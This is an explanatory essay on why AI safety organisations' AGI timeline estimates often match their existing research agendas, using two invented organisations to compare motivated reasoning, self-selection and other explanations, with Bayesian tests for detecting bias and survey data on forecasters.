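# When AI timeline estimates suit an organisation's existing safety agenda

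## How a timeline estimate and a research agenda come to match

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but AI safety organisations, which try to keep such systems from doing great harm, have to plan around a guess. Often the guess makes an organisation's work look well chosen. Critics then accuse the group of believing what suits it, and the group replies that it picked the work because of the belief. Either can be right, but these and other possible explanations look much alike from outside.

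The Cedar Institute and Harbour Lab are two invented organisations. Cedar employs mathematicians who study what goals and rational choice are, so that engineers can one day build AI on a sound theory. Its director thinks the programme needs about 25 years, and expects AGI around 2060. Harbour tries to trick today's commercial AI models into lying or breaking rules, then looks for training methods that prevent this. Its staff expect AGI in 2029. If the dates were swapped, neither agenda would make sense. Cedar would finish its theory about two decades after AGI arrived, too late for engineers to use it, and Harbour would be working on models that nobody would still be running when AGI arrived.

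### Timelines, takeoff and fit

Those dates are shorthand for a *timeline*, a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or another stated level of AI, arrives. People usually quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The median alone doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Cedar's director can hold a median of 2060 and still give AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving before 2032.

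The level of AI matters as much as the date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a research group, give separate forecasts for two levels. They expect "superhuman AI researchers" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

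*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it. A forecaster can be right about the timeline but wrong about takeoff speed, and Tadepalli (2026) raises this objection to the AI Futures forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research helps predict when that research will be automated, but it doesn't show whether automated researchers would then quickly overtake people at everything else, which may depend on slow work such as collecting data in other fields.

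Still, late AGI and a slower takeoff probably go together. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons to expect this. First, AI will probably automate the quick ways of improving AI (better software) before the slow ones (designing and manufacturing more chips). Second, if each increase in intelligence is hard and expensive, both reaching AGI and improving on it will take longer.

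An organisation's *agenda* is the work it already pursues, with the staff, funding and reputation that depend on it. *Fit* is the match between the organisation's timeline or takeoff estimate and the estimate that makes its agenda look most valuable. Forethought gives examples of work whose value can depend strongly on when AI research becomes fully automated. Outreach to high-school students is worth much less if this happens by the end of 2027 than if it happens in 2035 or 2045, and so is backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to climb. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if it happens early.

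The speed of takeoff also matters to both invented groups. Many methods for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and Forethought expects those methods to work less well if capabilities rise fast. So Harbour should hope that AGI comes soon and then advances slowly. Cedar should hope for a late arrival and a fast takeoff, because a long period of human-level AI would let AI mathematicians do much of its work. If Forethought is right about how timelines and takeoff speed are related, neither group should expect its ideal combination, and an organisation that forecasts both its ideal date and its ideal takeoff speed has more to explain than one that forecasts only its ideal date.

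An organisation's timeline estimate can fit its agenda more or less closely, and in many groups the two don't fit. Forethought points out that many strategies are useful across a range of AGI dates, and that work aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. There are also clear mismatches. *ai safety landscape and strategic gap* cites forecasts of a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years, and lists underfunded activities, such as live demonstrations for decision-makers and public mobilisation, that may do more good than research if timelines are short. It suggests the reason for the mismatch is that research carries more prestige. An observer who looks only for matches will miss cases like this and overestimate how common matches are.

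### Five routes to a match

Motivated reasoning means reaching a belief partly because it is welcome, usually without being aware of it. Here, the agenda influences the estimate. Harbour's staff accept a paper that suggests rapid progress but look for the flaw in one that suggests a plateau. They stop searching once the answer looks right, without anyone lying. A belief can be frightening and still welcome, as "AGI in three years" is when it makes a small lab's work urgent and its staff important. Even if the staff's answer is correct, their reasoning is faulty, because they would have reached the same answer had the evidence been somewhat different.

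Self-selection works the other way, with people's estimates influencing which agenda they choose to work on. Suppose a few hundred people form honest but noisy guesses, spread evenly between 5 and 35 years from now. Those who guess under 15 years apply to Harbour, those who guess over 25 apply to Cedar, and the rest do something else. The average guess is then 10 years at Harbour and 30 at Cedar. Nobody has reasoned badly, since it is sensible to choose work that suits one's beliefs.

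Counting Harbour's forty employees as forty independent sources of evidence is a mistake. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, makes the same point about AI experts in general. A person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on traits such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so the experts' average reflects who joined as well as what they know. AI Impacts estimated that this biases the average towards early dates by decades. Self-selection can also turn into motivated reasoning over time. After ten years, someone who joined Harbour for good reasons has a salary and a reputation that depend on those reasons still holding.

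A funder or an audience can produce a match without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation gives money only to groups that expect AGI soon, those groups grow and the others shrink. The cause runs from the reward to which estimates survive and get heard. (The reward can also tempt people to shade their estimates, which is motivated reasoning again, or to state estimates they don't hold, which is dishonesty.)

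A similar filter affects which predictions become public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect AI within a decade worry more and therefore talk more, and that publishers prefer alarming books. Record-keeping can add to the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and a dataset of AI predictions listed Kurzweil's side but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts put the combined effect at less than a decade by comparing public statements with surveys, where such filters should be weaker. A reader can correct for this error in the public record without accusing any forecaster of bias. Rewards can also favour late dates, since a professor who fears sounding like a crank has a reason to say "not in my lifetime" or to keep quiet.

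One group may also know more than others. A lab that tests new models every week may notice a jump in ability months before anyone else, shorten its timeline, and move its staff to urgent work. The estimate and the agenda then match because the same evidence led to both, and there is no error. The AI Futures Project's revision in November 2026 drew on evidence of this kind. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance, so they moved their dates.

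This kind of access deserves some deference, within limits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a large survey of researchers, treats familiarity with the technology as a good basis for educated guesses, but adds that the people it polled are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting. People with the same evidence can also disagree. Tadepalli started from the same METR report, largely confirmed its findings, and still rejected the forecast built on it.

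Finally, a group may plan for a timeline it does not think is the most likely. Forethought separates the probability of a timeline from its *leverage*, the good that a given effort does if that timeline turns out to be true. A researcher who gives AGI before 2030 only a one-in-four chance can sensibly plan for it if the work would do more than three times as much good in that case as in the others. Leverage then shapes the agenda without changing the estimate, and the two seem to match partly because observers infer the group's beliefs from its plans. This is fine as long as the group keeps its plans distinct from its estimates. But "we plan for 2029" can easily become "we expect 2029", especially in a grant application, and new staff may never learn that there was a difference.

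### Biased organisations with fair-minded members

All of this can happen even if every member of an organisation reasons fairly. Suppose Cedar has nine researchers, whose median estimates are 5, 7, 9, 14, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 years. The three with the shortest timelines reasonably decide that they no longer want to do theoretical work that takes decades, and they leave for Harbour. Their departure raises Cedar's middle estimate from 20 years to 27.5, without any new evidence or anyone changing their estimate. Cedar has also lost the people most likely to object to its next strategy paper.

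Hiring works on the same principle from the other end. An interviewer at Harbour who asks why a candidate wants the job will hear about short timelines from the keenest applicants, and a candidate who expects AGI in 2060 will sound uncommitted. Deference then narrows the range further. A new employee who has spent a month on the question has good grounds to lean towards a director who has spent ten years on it. If thirty employees do this, the organisation appears to hold thirty opinions and in fact holds something nearer to two. (Employees could guard against this by also reporting the estimate they would give before deferring to anyone.)

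Grant applications and public debates add to the pressure. An application has to explain why the work matters, so somebody at Cedar writes the best case for a late AGI. Conference organisers then invite that person to defend late timelines on a panel, because few others would. After years of making the best case for one side, people tend to forget that it was only a case, and their listeners may never have known. Accusing individuals, or defending them as honest, overlooks most of this process.

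### Suspicious convergence, and a critique that fits everything

Many AI safety groups drew their people and money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. One of its members, a doctor named Gregory Lewis, wrote a warning that applies directly to timeline estimates that match an organisation's existing agenda. He called the pattern "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, a man named Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When told that the real question is human welfare, Oliver concludes that the opera is best for that too.

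Suspicion of such a match has a statistical basis. If twenty options are ranked independently on two measures, the top option on one has a one-in-twenty chance of being top on the other. If the rankings are identical, the chance is 100%. Most real pairs of measures correlate loosely, so the top option on one will probably do well on the other but seldom come first. Lewis gives two reasons for this. Pushing hard for one goal usually means sacrificing some of the other, and among the many options that are merely good on the first measure, one is likely to score higher on the second by chance. The coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, when the two measures are nearly the same, or when a handful of options are far better than the rest.

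The match between Cedar's agenda and its timeline estimate is weaker evidence of bias than people sometimes suppose, because self-selection would produce it anyway. Lewis's warning applies when the estimate changes and the agenda doesn't. If Cedar's director moves the median from 2060 to 2031 and then finds, for new reasons, that the same theorems are still the best thing to work on, the case is like that of Oliver and the opera. Lewis treats it as a clue to bias when a new belief doesn't change related ones. The weaker claim that the theorems are still *useful* on the new date should arouse little suspicion.

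Lewis noted that a biased person may be right and may have sound arguments, so the listener should discount the testimony somewhat and continue the discussion. Openly accusing someone of bias tends to fail because the accusation is easy to return. Oliver, for example, can say that his critic is biased against opera. Lewis also admitted to having made the same sort of argument for global poverty charities.

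Linch Zhang's 2021 critique went further, considering both motivated reasoning and selection in who speaks. Zhang quotes a consultant who had analysed a medical device's cost-effectiveness for the company developing it. Rereading the work about a decade later, the consultant saw that nearly every choice leaned slightly towards the device. Each choice was reasonable, peer review caught nothing, and the consultant had felt objective throughout. Small leanings like these can compound into a large error. If a forecaster multiplies eight quantities and shades each by 10% in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of more than two.

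Zhang uses cryptocurrency to illustrate selection. Most start-ups in the field made sense only to people who thought Bitcoin had a fair chance of rising about fivefold, so the field filled with people who believed it would, even if each had begun with an unbiased guess. Zhang thought effective altruism was especially vulnerable because its members often had strong prior reasons to want a particular answer, got little feedback from results and talked mostly to each other. AI timelines share at least the feedback problem, because AGI arrives only once and a forecaster who says 2060 can wait a long time to learn whether that date was right.

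An obvious objection to this kind of critique is that it applies to almost anything. Safety groups gain from short timelines because alarmed people donate, but AI companies also gain from playing down danger because it reassures customers. The same argument could be made about nuclear war or climate change. If an explanation would fit the opposite belief equally well, there is no reason to prefer it in this case. Zhang anticipated this objection and introduced the piece as a deliberate, even hypocritical, use of a fully general argument, claiming only that the evidence was consistent with widespread bias. A year later, Zhang judged that the piece had provoked a lot of heated argument but, as far as Zhang knew, had produced nothing useful, and resolved to make future criticisms more precise.

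General arguments about motive seem to be a reason to check an estimate, but they apply equally to Cedar and Harbour, so they cannot show which of the two is biased. To find out, a critic needs a prediction that differs among the five routes.

### A motivated belief can be true

Proving that an organisation had a motive for its estimate wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong. Harbour's staff might believe AGI will arrive in 2029 entirely because that date flatters them, and it might still arrive then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The leaders of AI companies, who have an enormous financial stake in people expecting fast progress, were a little too optimistic. Almost everyone else underestimated progress, most of all the general public and superforecasters, who have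 excellent records of predicting geopolitical events.

AI researchers predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters but still underestimated it, even though optimists about AI may be more likely to enter the field. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem.

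Todd also has a stake, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. The evidence since then is a year and a half of benchmark scores and revenue, not the arrival of AGI, but anyone can check the scores. Todd reckons that a listener who expected in six to eighteen months what company leaders promised within six would have done pretty well. Dismissing those forecasts because of who made them would have left the listener with worse ones.

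## How a motivated estimate could be detected

Decades of psychology experiments have reliably found that people are biased in how they treat evidence they would rather not believe. The experiments rarely settle whether someone reached a conclusion because it was welcome or because it agreed with what they already thought. A critic of Cedar or Harbour has the same problem and far less data.

### Choosing and judging evidence

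In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of article titles, half of which support their view and half of which contradict it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 300 results of this kind and found that people were almost twice as likely to pick an article that agreed with them as one that didn't (an odds ratio of 1.92).

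The bias varied a lot around that average. It was about twice as strong on questions that touched people's lasting values, such as abortion, as on other questions. It reversed when the opposing material was more useful, for example when participants expected to debate the issue and needed to know the other side's case.

People also tend to judge evidence more favourably when it supports their side. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments with 262 American students, on gun control and affirmative action. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and rate each argument fairly, but the students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Those who knew the most about politics, and those with the strongest views, spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disliked. When asked to list their thoughts,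 students wrote far more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were objections. When students could choose which arguments to read, the knowledgeable ones took 70–75% of them from like-minded groups.

Students who knew little or didn't much care showed little or no bias in their ratings. AI forecasters know a great deal and care very much, so they may be more prone to bias. Their knowledge can help them find flaws in bad arguments, but they can also use it to come up with objections to good ones.

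### Was it the wish or the earlier belief?

When a Harbour researcher looks for the flaw in a paper predicting a plateau, this may be motivated reasoning, but it could also be justified. The researcher already expects AGI in 2029, perhaps on good grounds, and a paper that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely than most to contain a mistake. Physicists look for the flaw in perpetual-motion machines for the same reason, and they aren't criticised for it.

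Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review this difficulty, which researchers call observational equivalence. People usually believe what they want to be true, so motivated reasoning and honest reliance on prior beliefs predict the same behaviour. Druckman and McGrath (2018) raise the point about climate change in the United States. Republicans may reject the evidence because they dislike its implications, or because they and Democrats disagree about which sources are credible. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy for the honest explanation of their own results, since an opinion formed over years may deserve more trust than a campaign group's leaflet.

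A few experiments have tried to separate the effects of belief and preference. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one from 2024, by Celniker and Ditto, that asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a made-up study, some without knowing its results. Both belief and preference affected their judgements. This design doesn't fully separate the two, because a person may believe that a policy works because they want it to.

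The appeal to prior beliefs excuses the Harbour researcher only if the belief in 2029 came from a fair look at the evidence. If the researcher spent five years reading mostly people who agreed, the belief is already biased, and using it to judge new papers repeats the error.

### Stakes, and mistakes that groups share

The cleanest way to find out how a stake affects people's estimates is to assign them one in an experiment. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes an experiment in which Mayraz assigned participants to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high price or a low one. Self-selection can't explain this, because the participants hadn't chosen their roles. Professionals managing real money seem to have a similar problem. Choi and Lou found that mutual fund managers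 traded more boldly after a good year, as though it had proved their skill, but did not trade more cautiously after a bad one.

Working in a group can strengthen or weaken the effect. Bénabou models a joint project whose members all receive bad news. Each can face the news or explain it away. Explaining it away is pleasant for now, because hope is pleasant, but leads to wasted effort later. A member's eventual payoff is

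θ × [α*e* + (1 − α)*E*],

where θ is the value of the project, *e* is the member's own effort, *E* is the average effort of the others, and α is the weight on one's own effort. Suppose the bad news means that θ is −10, and α is 0.4. A member who faces the news and stops work (*e* = 0) has nothing to dread if the others stop as well. If the others carry on (*E* = 1), the same member has to look forward to a loss of 6, and denial becomes more tempting.

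Denial spreads when other people's denial does harm. If colleagues' misplaced optimism does some good, it softens the bad news for everyone else and makes the truth easier to accept. The shared belief can leave everyone worse off, even though each member, given what the others are doing, finds it more comfortable to ignore the bad news. The model also predicts that staff will take their beliefs from their leaders where leaders affect staff more than staff affect leaders.

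At Cedar, the bad news might be strong evidence that AGI will arrive before the theory is ready. If the director and most of the staff keep committing the institute's money and reputation to the theory, a junior mathematician who accepts the evidence also has to accept that both will suffer. This is plausible, but it comes from Bénabou's model. When he wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated beliefs at the level of a whole firm, and the supporting evidence came from case studies and official inquiries, such as those into NASA's shuttle accidents.

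People who forecast AI probably share the direction of this bias, but not its size. About 84% of the samples in the review by Hart and colleagues were university students, mostly in laboratories, and few had a career at stake. The handful of samples that went beyond students showed a stronger bias. Experts can be biased too, since clinical psychologists also favour evidence that agrees with their views when they make diagnoses. Hutmacher and colleagues add that motivated reasoning seems most common when the evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about AGI is very ambiguous. They also report that rewards for accuracy and feedback about bias both reduce it somewhat, and a forecaster who expects hostile questions has a practical reason to read opposing arguments. It would be surprising if AI forecasters were free of the bias, but that doesn't establish whether Harbour's 2029 estimate is an instance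 of it.

### How much a match should raise suspicion

A critic can use Bayes' rule to work out how much suspicion a match between estimate and agenda justifies. The critic starts with the odds that the estimate is motivated, then multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the match if the estimate is motivated divided by the probability of the match if it is not.

As an invented example, suppose the critic starts with a 30% suspicion that Harbour's estimate is motivated, which is odds of 3 to 7. If it is motivated, the chance that it matches Harbour's agenda is 0.9. If it isn't, Harbour's staff chose their jobs to suit their beliefs, and the chance of a match is 0.8. Seeing a match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which makes them 3.375 to 7 and raises the suspicion from 30% to only about 33%.

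Now suppose the rival explanation is that Harbour's staff took their jobs for the salary and location, without thinking about timelines. A match then has a probability of 0.4, so the ratio is 2.25 and the suspicion rises to about 49%. The same match is much stronger evidence against a group whose members had no reason to choose their employer based on timelines.

A match between an organisation's estimate and its agenda is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Even if motivated reasoning made a match certain, finding one would raise the probability that the estimate is motivated from 30% to only 35%, because a match has a probability of 0.8 under self-selection. A mismatch would be stronger evidence, though against motivated reasoning. It has a probability of 0.1 if the estimate is motivated and 0.2 under self-selection, so finding one would lower the 30% to about 18%.

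A critic therefore needs observations that are much more likely under motivated reasoning than under self-selection, or the reverse. If the critic starts with a 30% probability of motivated reasoning, a result three times as likely under motivated reasoning as under self-selection would raise it to 56%, and two independent results of that strength would raise it to 79%. Six tests might produce such results, though none does so reliably and their results often overlap.

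### Did the estimate come before the agenda?

If Harbour's founders wrote in 2019 that AGI would arrive around 2030, and started the lab in 2022, self-selection explains the match. If they started the lab with no view on timelines and came to expect AGI in 2029 after three years of fundraising, motivated reasoning looks more likely. Dated documents are much better evidence than memories, since people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think. Job changes are especially useful evidence, because a researcher who changes their estimate and then joins a group that shares it was probably following the evidence, or at least a belief, while a change six months after the move may have been influenced by the salary. The order matters, for instance, in judging Mechanize, an automation company founded by former staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI.

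But a late estimate isn't necessarily motivated. A 23-year-old may join Harbour with no opinion and form one by testing new models every week, which is a good way to form one. An early estimate isn't necessarily fair either, since a founder's honest belief from 2019 can become motivated once people's jobs depend on it.

### Do welcome and unwelcome news count equally?

A group that wants AGI to come soon may shorten its timeline when a new model impresses and find excuses when one disappoints. Bénabou cites two experiments that found a similar pattern when people received information about how their IQ ranked against others'. They adjusted their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires after bad news, and came closer to it after good news. The pattern vanished when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that the ranks carried no information about the person. Researchers still dispute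 this line of work. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, critics argue that the lopsided updating may be a statistical artefact of the experiments' design, and defenders have answered them.

An unbiased estimate can move by different amounts in response to different results. Suppose an organisation gives "AGI by 2035" a probability of 60%, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the next model will do well on some hard test. If success would raise the estimate to 64%, failure has to lower it to 48%, because 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 48 = 60. The expected result therefore raises the estimate by 4 points, while the surprising one lowers it by 12. An observer who saw four successes and four modest increases couldn't tell whether the organisation was biased, but a failure followed by a drop of only 2 points would suggest that it was.

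This balance holds for any forecaster who follows Bayes' rule. The probability they give a fixed event today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it next year, weighted by how likely each is. If Harbour expected to be more confident next year than it is now, it should be more confident already.

An unbiased forecast can still move one way for a long time. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years if it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it arrives within the decade is about 40%. After one year without AGI, nine years remain and the probability falls to 37%. There was also a 5% chance that AGI would arrive that year and raise the probability to 100%, and the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, average about 40%. Anyone looking at old forecasts today sees only the case where AGI hasn't arrived, so they should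 expect a slow decline from an unbiased forecaster who heard no other news.

Rationality also constrains how much a probability should move in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A little algebra shows why:

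(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The left-hand side is one period's movement minus that period's fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2*p* − 1 is known today and *p* − *q* averages zero because there is no drift, so the whole expression averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a person estimating the probability that both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16 (the change squared). If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

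A forecaster who moves much more than this, over many questions, is overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence. One who moves much less is underreacting, or clinging to a first impression. Neither finding alone identifies a motive. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. These people had no obvious stake in most of the answers, yet on average they moved 20% too much. Drift is a better sign of a steady pull towards one favoured answer, but to test for it, the critic must specify beforehand which answer the group favours.

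### Why medians and short records don't work

Most AI groups publish a median date for AGI, and the no-drift rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a rational forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and will learn next year which it is. The median is 2030. Next year it will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, so the forecaster already expects it to move 12 years later on average. The rule does apply to the probability of AGI by 2035, which starts at 60% and will become either 100% or zero, so its expected value next year is still 60%.

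The size of a change in the median is also hard to interpret, because a small change in belief can move it by many years. If a forecaster puts 48% before 2040, 4% between 2040 and 2060, and 48% after that, a shift of three percentage points can move the median from about 2050 to before 2040. A rational forecaster's average date, unlike the median, has no predictable drift, but Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of reported averages, however volatile, could come from a rational person. A 30-point swing in a probability is always large because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but a ten-year change in an expected date may be large or small, depending on how widely the forecaster spread the possibilities.

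Probabilities of an event avoid these problems if its deadline and definition stay the same. The deadline in "AGI within ten years" moves a year later each year, and a group that changes its definition of AGI between forecasts is also forecasting a different event.

Even a perfect record of estimates is usually too short to show that a forecaster is irrational. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a one in twenty chance of total movement above 5 by the time the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold to 2.69 with a further argument, and think from numerical work that the true figure is nearer 1.31. But a revision of ten percentage points adds only 0.01, so it would take 131 of them to reach 1.31. Augenblick and Rabin's main test pools many questions, and they advise against using it on less than 3 units of movement, or 300 such revisions. Too little movement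 in a single record can never prove irrationality, because a rational person may have received a long run of small, reassuring signals.

Drift isn't much easier to detect. Suppose each year's news justifies moving the estimate 5 points up or down with equal probability, and Harbour makes the upward moves in full but only half of each downward move. This serious bias raises the estimate by 1.25 points a year on average. After eight years, Harbour would be about 10 points too high, but chance alone would commonly move a fair forecaster about 14 points either way. The bias would reach twice the size of the chance variation only after 64 independent updates, and nobody has that many from one organisation about AGI. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have moved both ways, provides more updates than most organisations, but still only a handful.

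### Would the agenda change if the estimate did?

Another test, suggested by Lewis's suspicion of convenient convergence, is whether Cedar's plans change when its estimate does. A critic can wait for the estimate to change, or ask the staff now what they would do if it did. Theoretical alignment researchers have faced the question of whether to change their plans as timelines shortened, and groups doing near-term empirical work would face it if timelines lengthened.

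If an organisation keeps the same agenda through every change in its timeline estimate, the agenda probably doesn't rest on the estimate. That makes the official reason for the work doubtful, but it hardly shows that the estimate is biased. If anything, a group that would do the same work whatever the estimate has less reason to skew it. The group may also have good reasons to keep its agenda. As Forethought notes, some work is useful across a wide range of timelines, and a mathematician with fifteen years of training may do more good with a mediocre plan in mathematics than with an excellent plan in machine learning. A small change in the estimate shouldn't overturn such a plan, but a change of thirty years should at least lead to some debate about it.

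### Do informed outsiders agree?

The ideal judges would know the subject and gain nothing from the answer, but such people are scarce because those who know most about AI tend to work on it. Superforecasters have little to gain from any particular date for AGI, yet in Todd's comparison they underestimated recent progress more than AI researchers did. Disagreement with outsiders alone therefore counts for little against a group, and it is a poor reason to dismiss AGI researchers for expecting AGI sooner than others do.

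The test is stronger if the group shares its evidence. Suppose Harbour's median is 2029, a panel of outsiders estimates 2040, and Harbour then shows the panel its unpublished results. If the panel moves to 2031, most of the gap came from information the panel lacked. If the panel stays at 2040, bias becomes more likely, although honest people can read the same evidence differently, as Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project did with METR's report. Agreement from people with the opposite stake is better still. If Cedar, which would prefer a late date, moved to 2032 after seeing Harbour's results, a critic would have trouble blaming Harbour's incentives for the estimate.

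### Does the group tell everyone the same thing, and act on it?

Comparing a group's statements with each other and with its conduct is a good way to catch dishonesty. For example, it might tell donors "three years" and regulators "sometime this century", then sign a fifteen-year lease. But this is a poor way to catch motivated reasoning, because people who have fooled themselves will give everyone the same estimate and spend their own money accordingly. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, so they evidently believed the optimistic view of housing that their business depended on.

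Inconsistency can also have innocent explanations. One number may refer to AI that can automate research and the other to AI that can do everything. Or the group may be planning for the date when its work could make the most difference rather than the most likely date. These explanations should be easy to check if somebody wrote down the definitions and reasons at the time. OpenAI's case for an early start and a slow takeoff can be compared with the company's later conduct, which is public.

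### Do past errors lean the group's way?

If a group gains from short timelines and this biases its estimates, its failed predictions should mostly have been too early. A critic can test this by first stating which direction would suit the group, then counting how many of the failed predictions erred that way. Choosing the direction after seeing the errors makes it too easy to find a motive. If a fair forecaster is equally likely to err early or late, at least eight out of ten errors will fall on the convenient side about 5% of the time.

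That calculation assumes the ten errors are independent, but one surprise often causes most of them. When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about coding, mathematics and revenue all come out too late, so ten errors may be little more evidence of bias than one. It is better to compare a group's forecasts with those that disinterested people made at the same time. If their dates were two years too late and Cedar's were two and a half, Cedar's interest in late dates explains at most half a year of its error. Open Philanthropy's 30-year estimate is old enough for a partial check of this kind. The final answer may be decades away, however, and a group can always improve its record by making only vague predictions.

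### Keeping records that allow the tests

Most of these tests fail for lack of material. An organisation that wanted its estimates to be checkable could supply it fairly easily, starting with dated forecasts. Once or twice a year, each researcher would give probabilities for a few fixed events, such as AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2050 under a written definition, and for some milestones due within two years, so that people can count the errors. The organisation should record the answers individually, before any discussion, and keep asking people after they leave. When three resignations raised Cedar's middle estimate, a record of the same nine people would have shown that nobody had changed their mind.

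Publishing a forecast commits the forecaster to it, and commitment to a view strengthens the preference for evidence that supports it. In the experiments reviewed by Hart and colleagues that varied commitment, this bias was almost three times as large when commitment was high as when it was low. Someone who has defended a 2029 forecast on a podcast will find it harder to abandon. Lodging individual forecasts privately with a third party and publishing them a year or two later may work better.

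An organisation that writes down in advance what would make it change course will find it harder to make excuses later. Harbour could state in January that if no AI system passes a specified test by the end of the following year, it will lower its probability of AGI by 2035 by at least ten points and reconsider half its projects. It would also state what result would make it expect AGI sooner. The conditions have to be ones that might occur. An organisation may sometimes be right to override them because the test turned out to measure the wrong thing, but it would then have to explain itself to people who had read the original. Bénabou's model gives a reason to make such commitments early, because members can see the value of protecting whoever might deliver bad news before it arrives but may all prefer to silence that person afterwards.

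Bets give people a reason to be accurate and require them to specify a date and a definition. They suit short-term milestones better than AGI itself, because a bet that pays in 2050 is worth little today, and someone who expects AGI to cause a catastrophe may doubt that they could collect their winnings. The stakes are also usually small, and a thousand dollars is unlikely to outweigh concern for one's career. In Mayraz's study, participants' interests affected their predictions even though they were paid for accuracy.

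Outside reviewers can do more if the organisation picks them before it knows their opinions, pays them regardless of what they conclude, and lets them publish. Using a method from Celniker and Ditto, they could judge the quality of a forecasting argument with the resulting date removed. A reviewer who finds the method sound without knowing whether it implies 2029 or 2060 can't easily reject it afterwards because of the date. Harbour could do the same internally, and could also assign someone to argue publicly for a late date, since people who expect a debate look for the other side's best evidence.

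## AGI researchers who expect AGI sooner than others do

In the dozen or so years after 2000, people who were trying to build AGI publicly predicted it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts thought self-selection was a likely reason. The data are old and limited, but they raise the question of whether the people closest to a technology expect it soon because they know more, or chose to work on it because they already expected it soon. That question applies equally to Harbour.

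### Forty-one public predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, collected public statements about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the speakers into people working on AGI, people working in other areas of AI, futurists, and everyone else. It reduces each statement to one date, roughly the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

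| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median estimates of the two groups of researchers are 18 years apart. The gap is only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but at least 60 years between the most sceptical.

Each median is based on very few predictions. With 13 predictions, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the third-earliest to the third-latest. With six, it runs from the earliest to the latest, so the 2101 figure is almost useless as a measure of what outsiders thought. Even these intervals assume a random sample, and MIRI's collection was not one.

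The speakers also made their predictions over at least 12 years, and nobody had asked them all the same question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that framing the same question differently can move survey estimates by 10 to 15 years. Differences in wording could account for some of the 18-year gap. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers.

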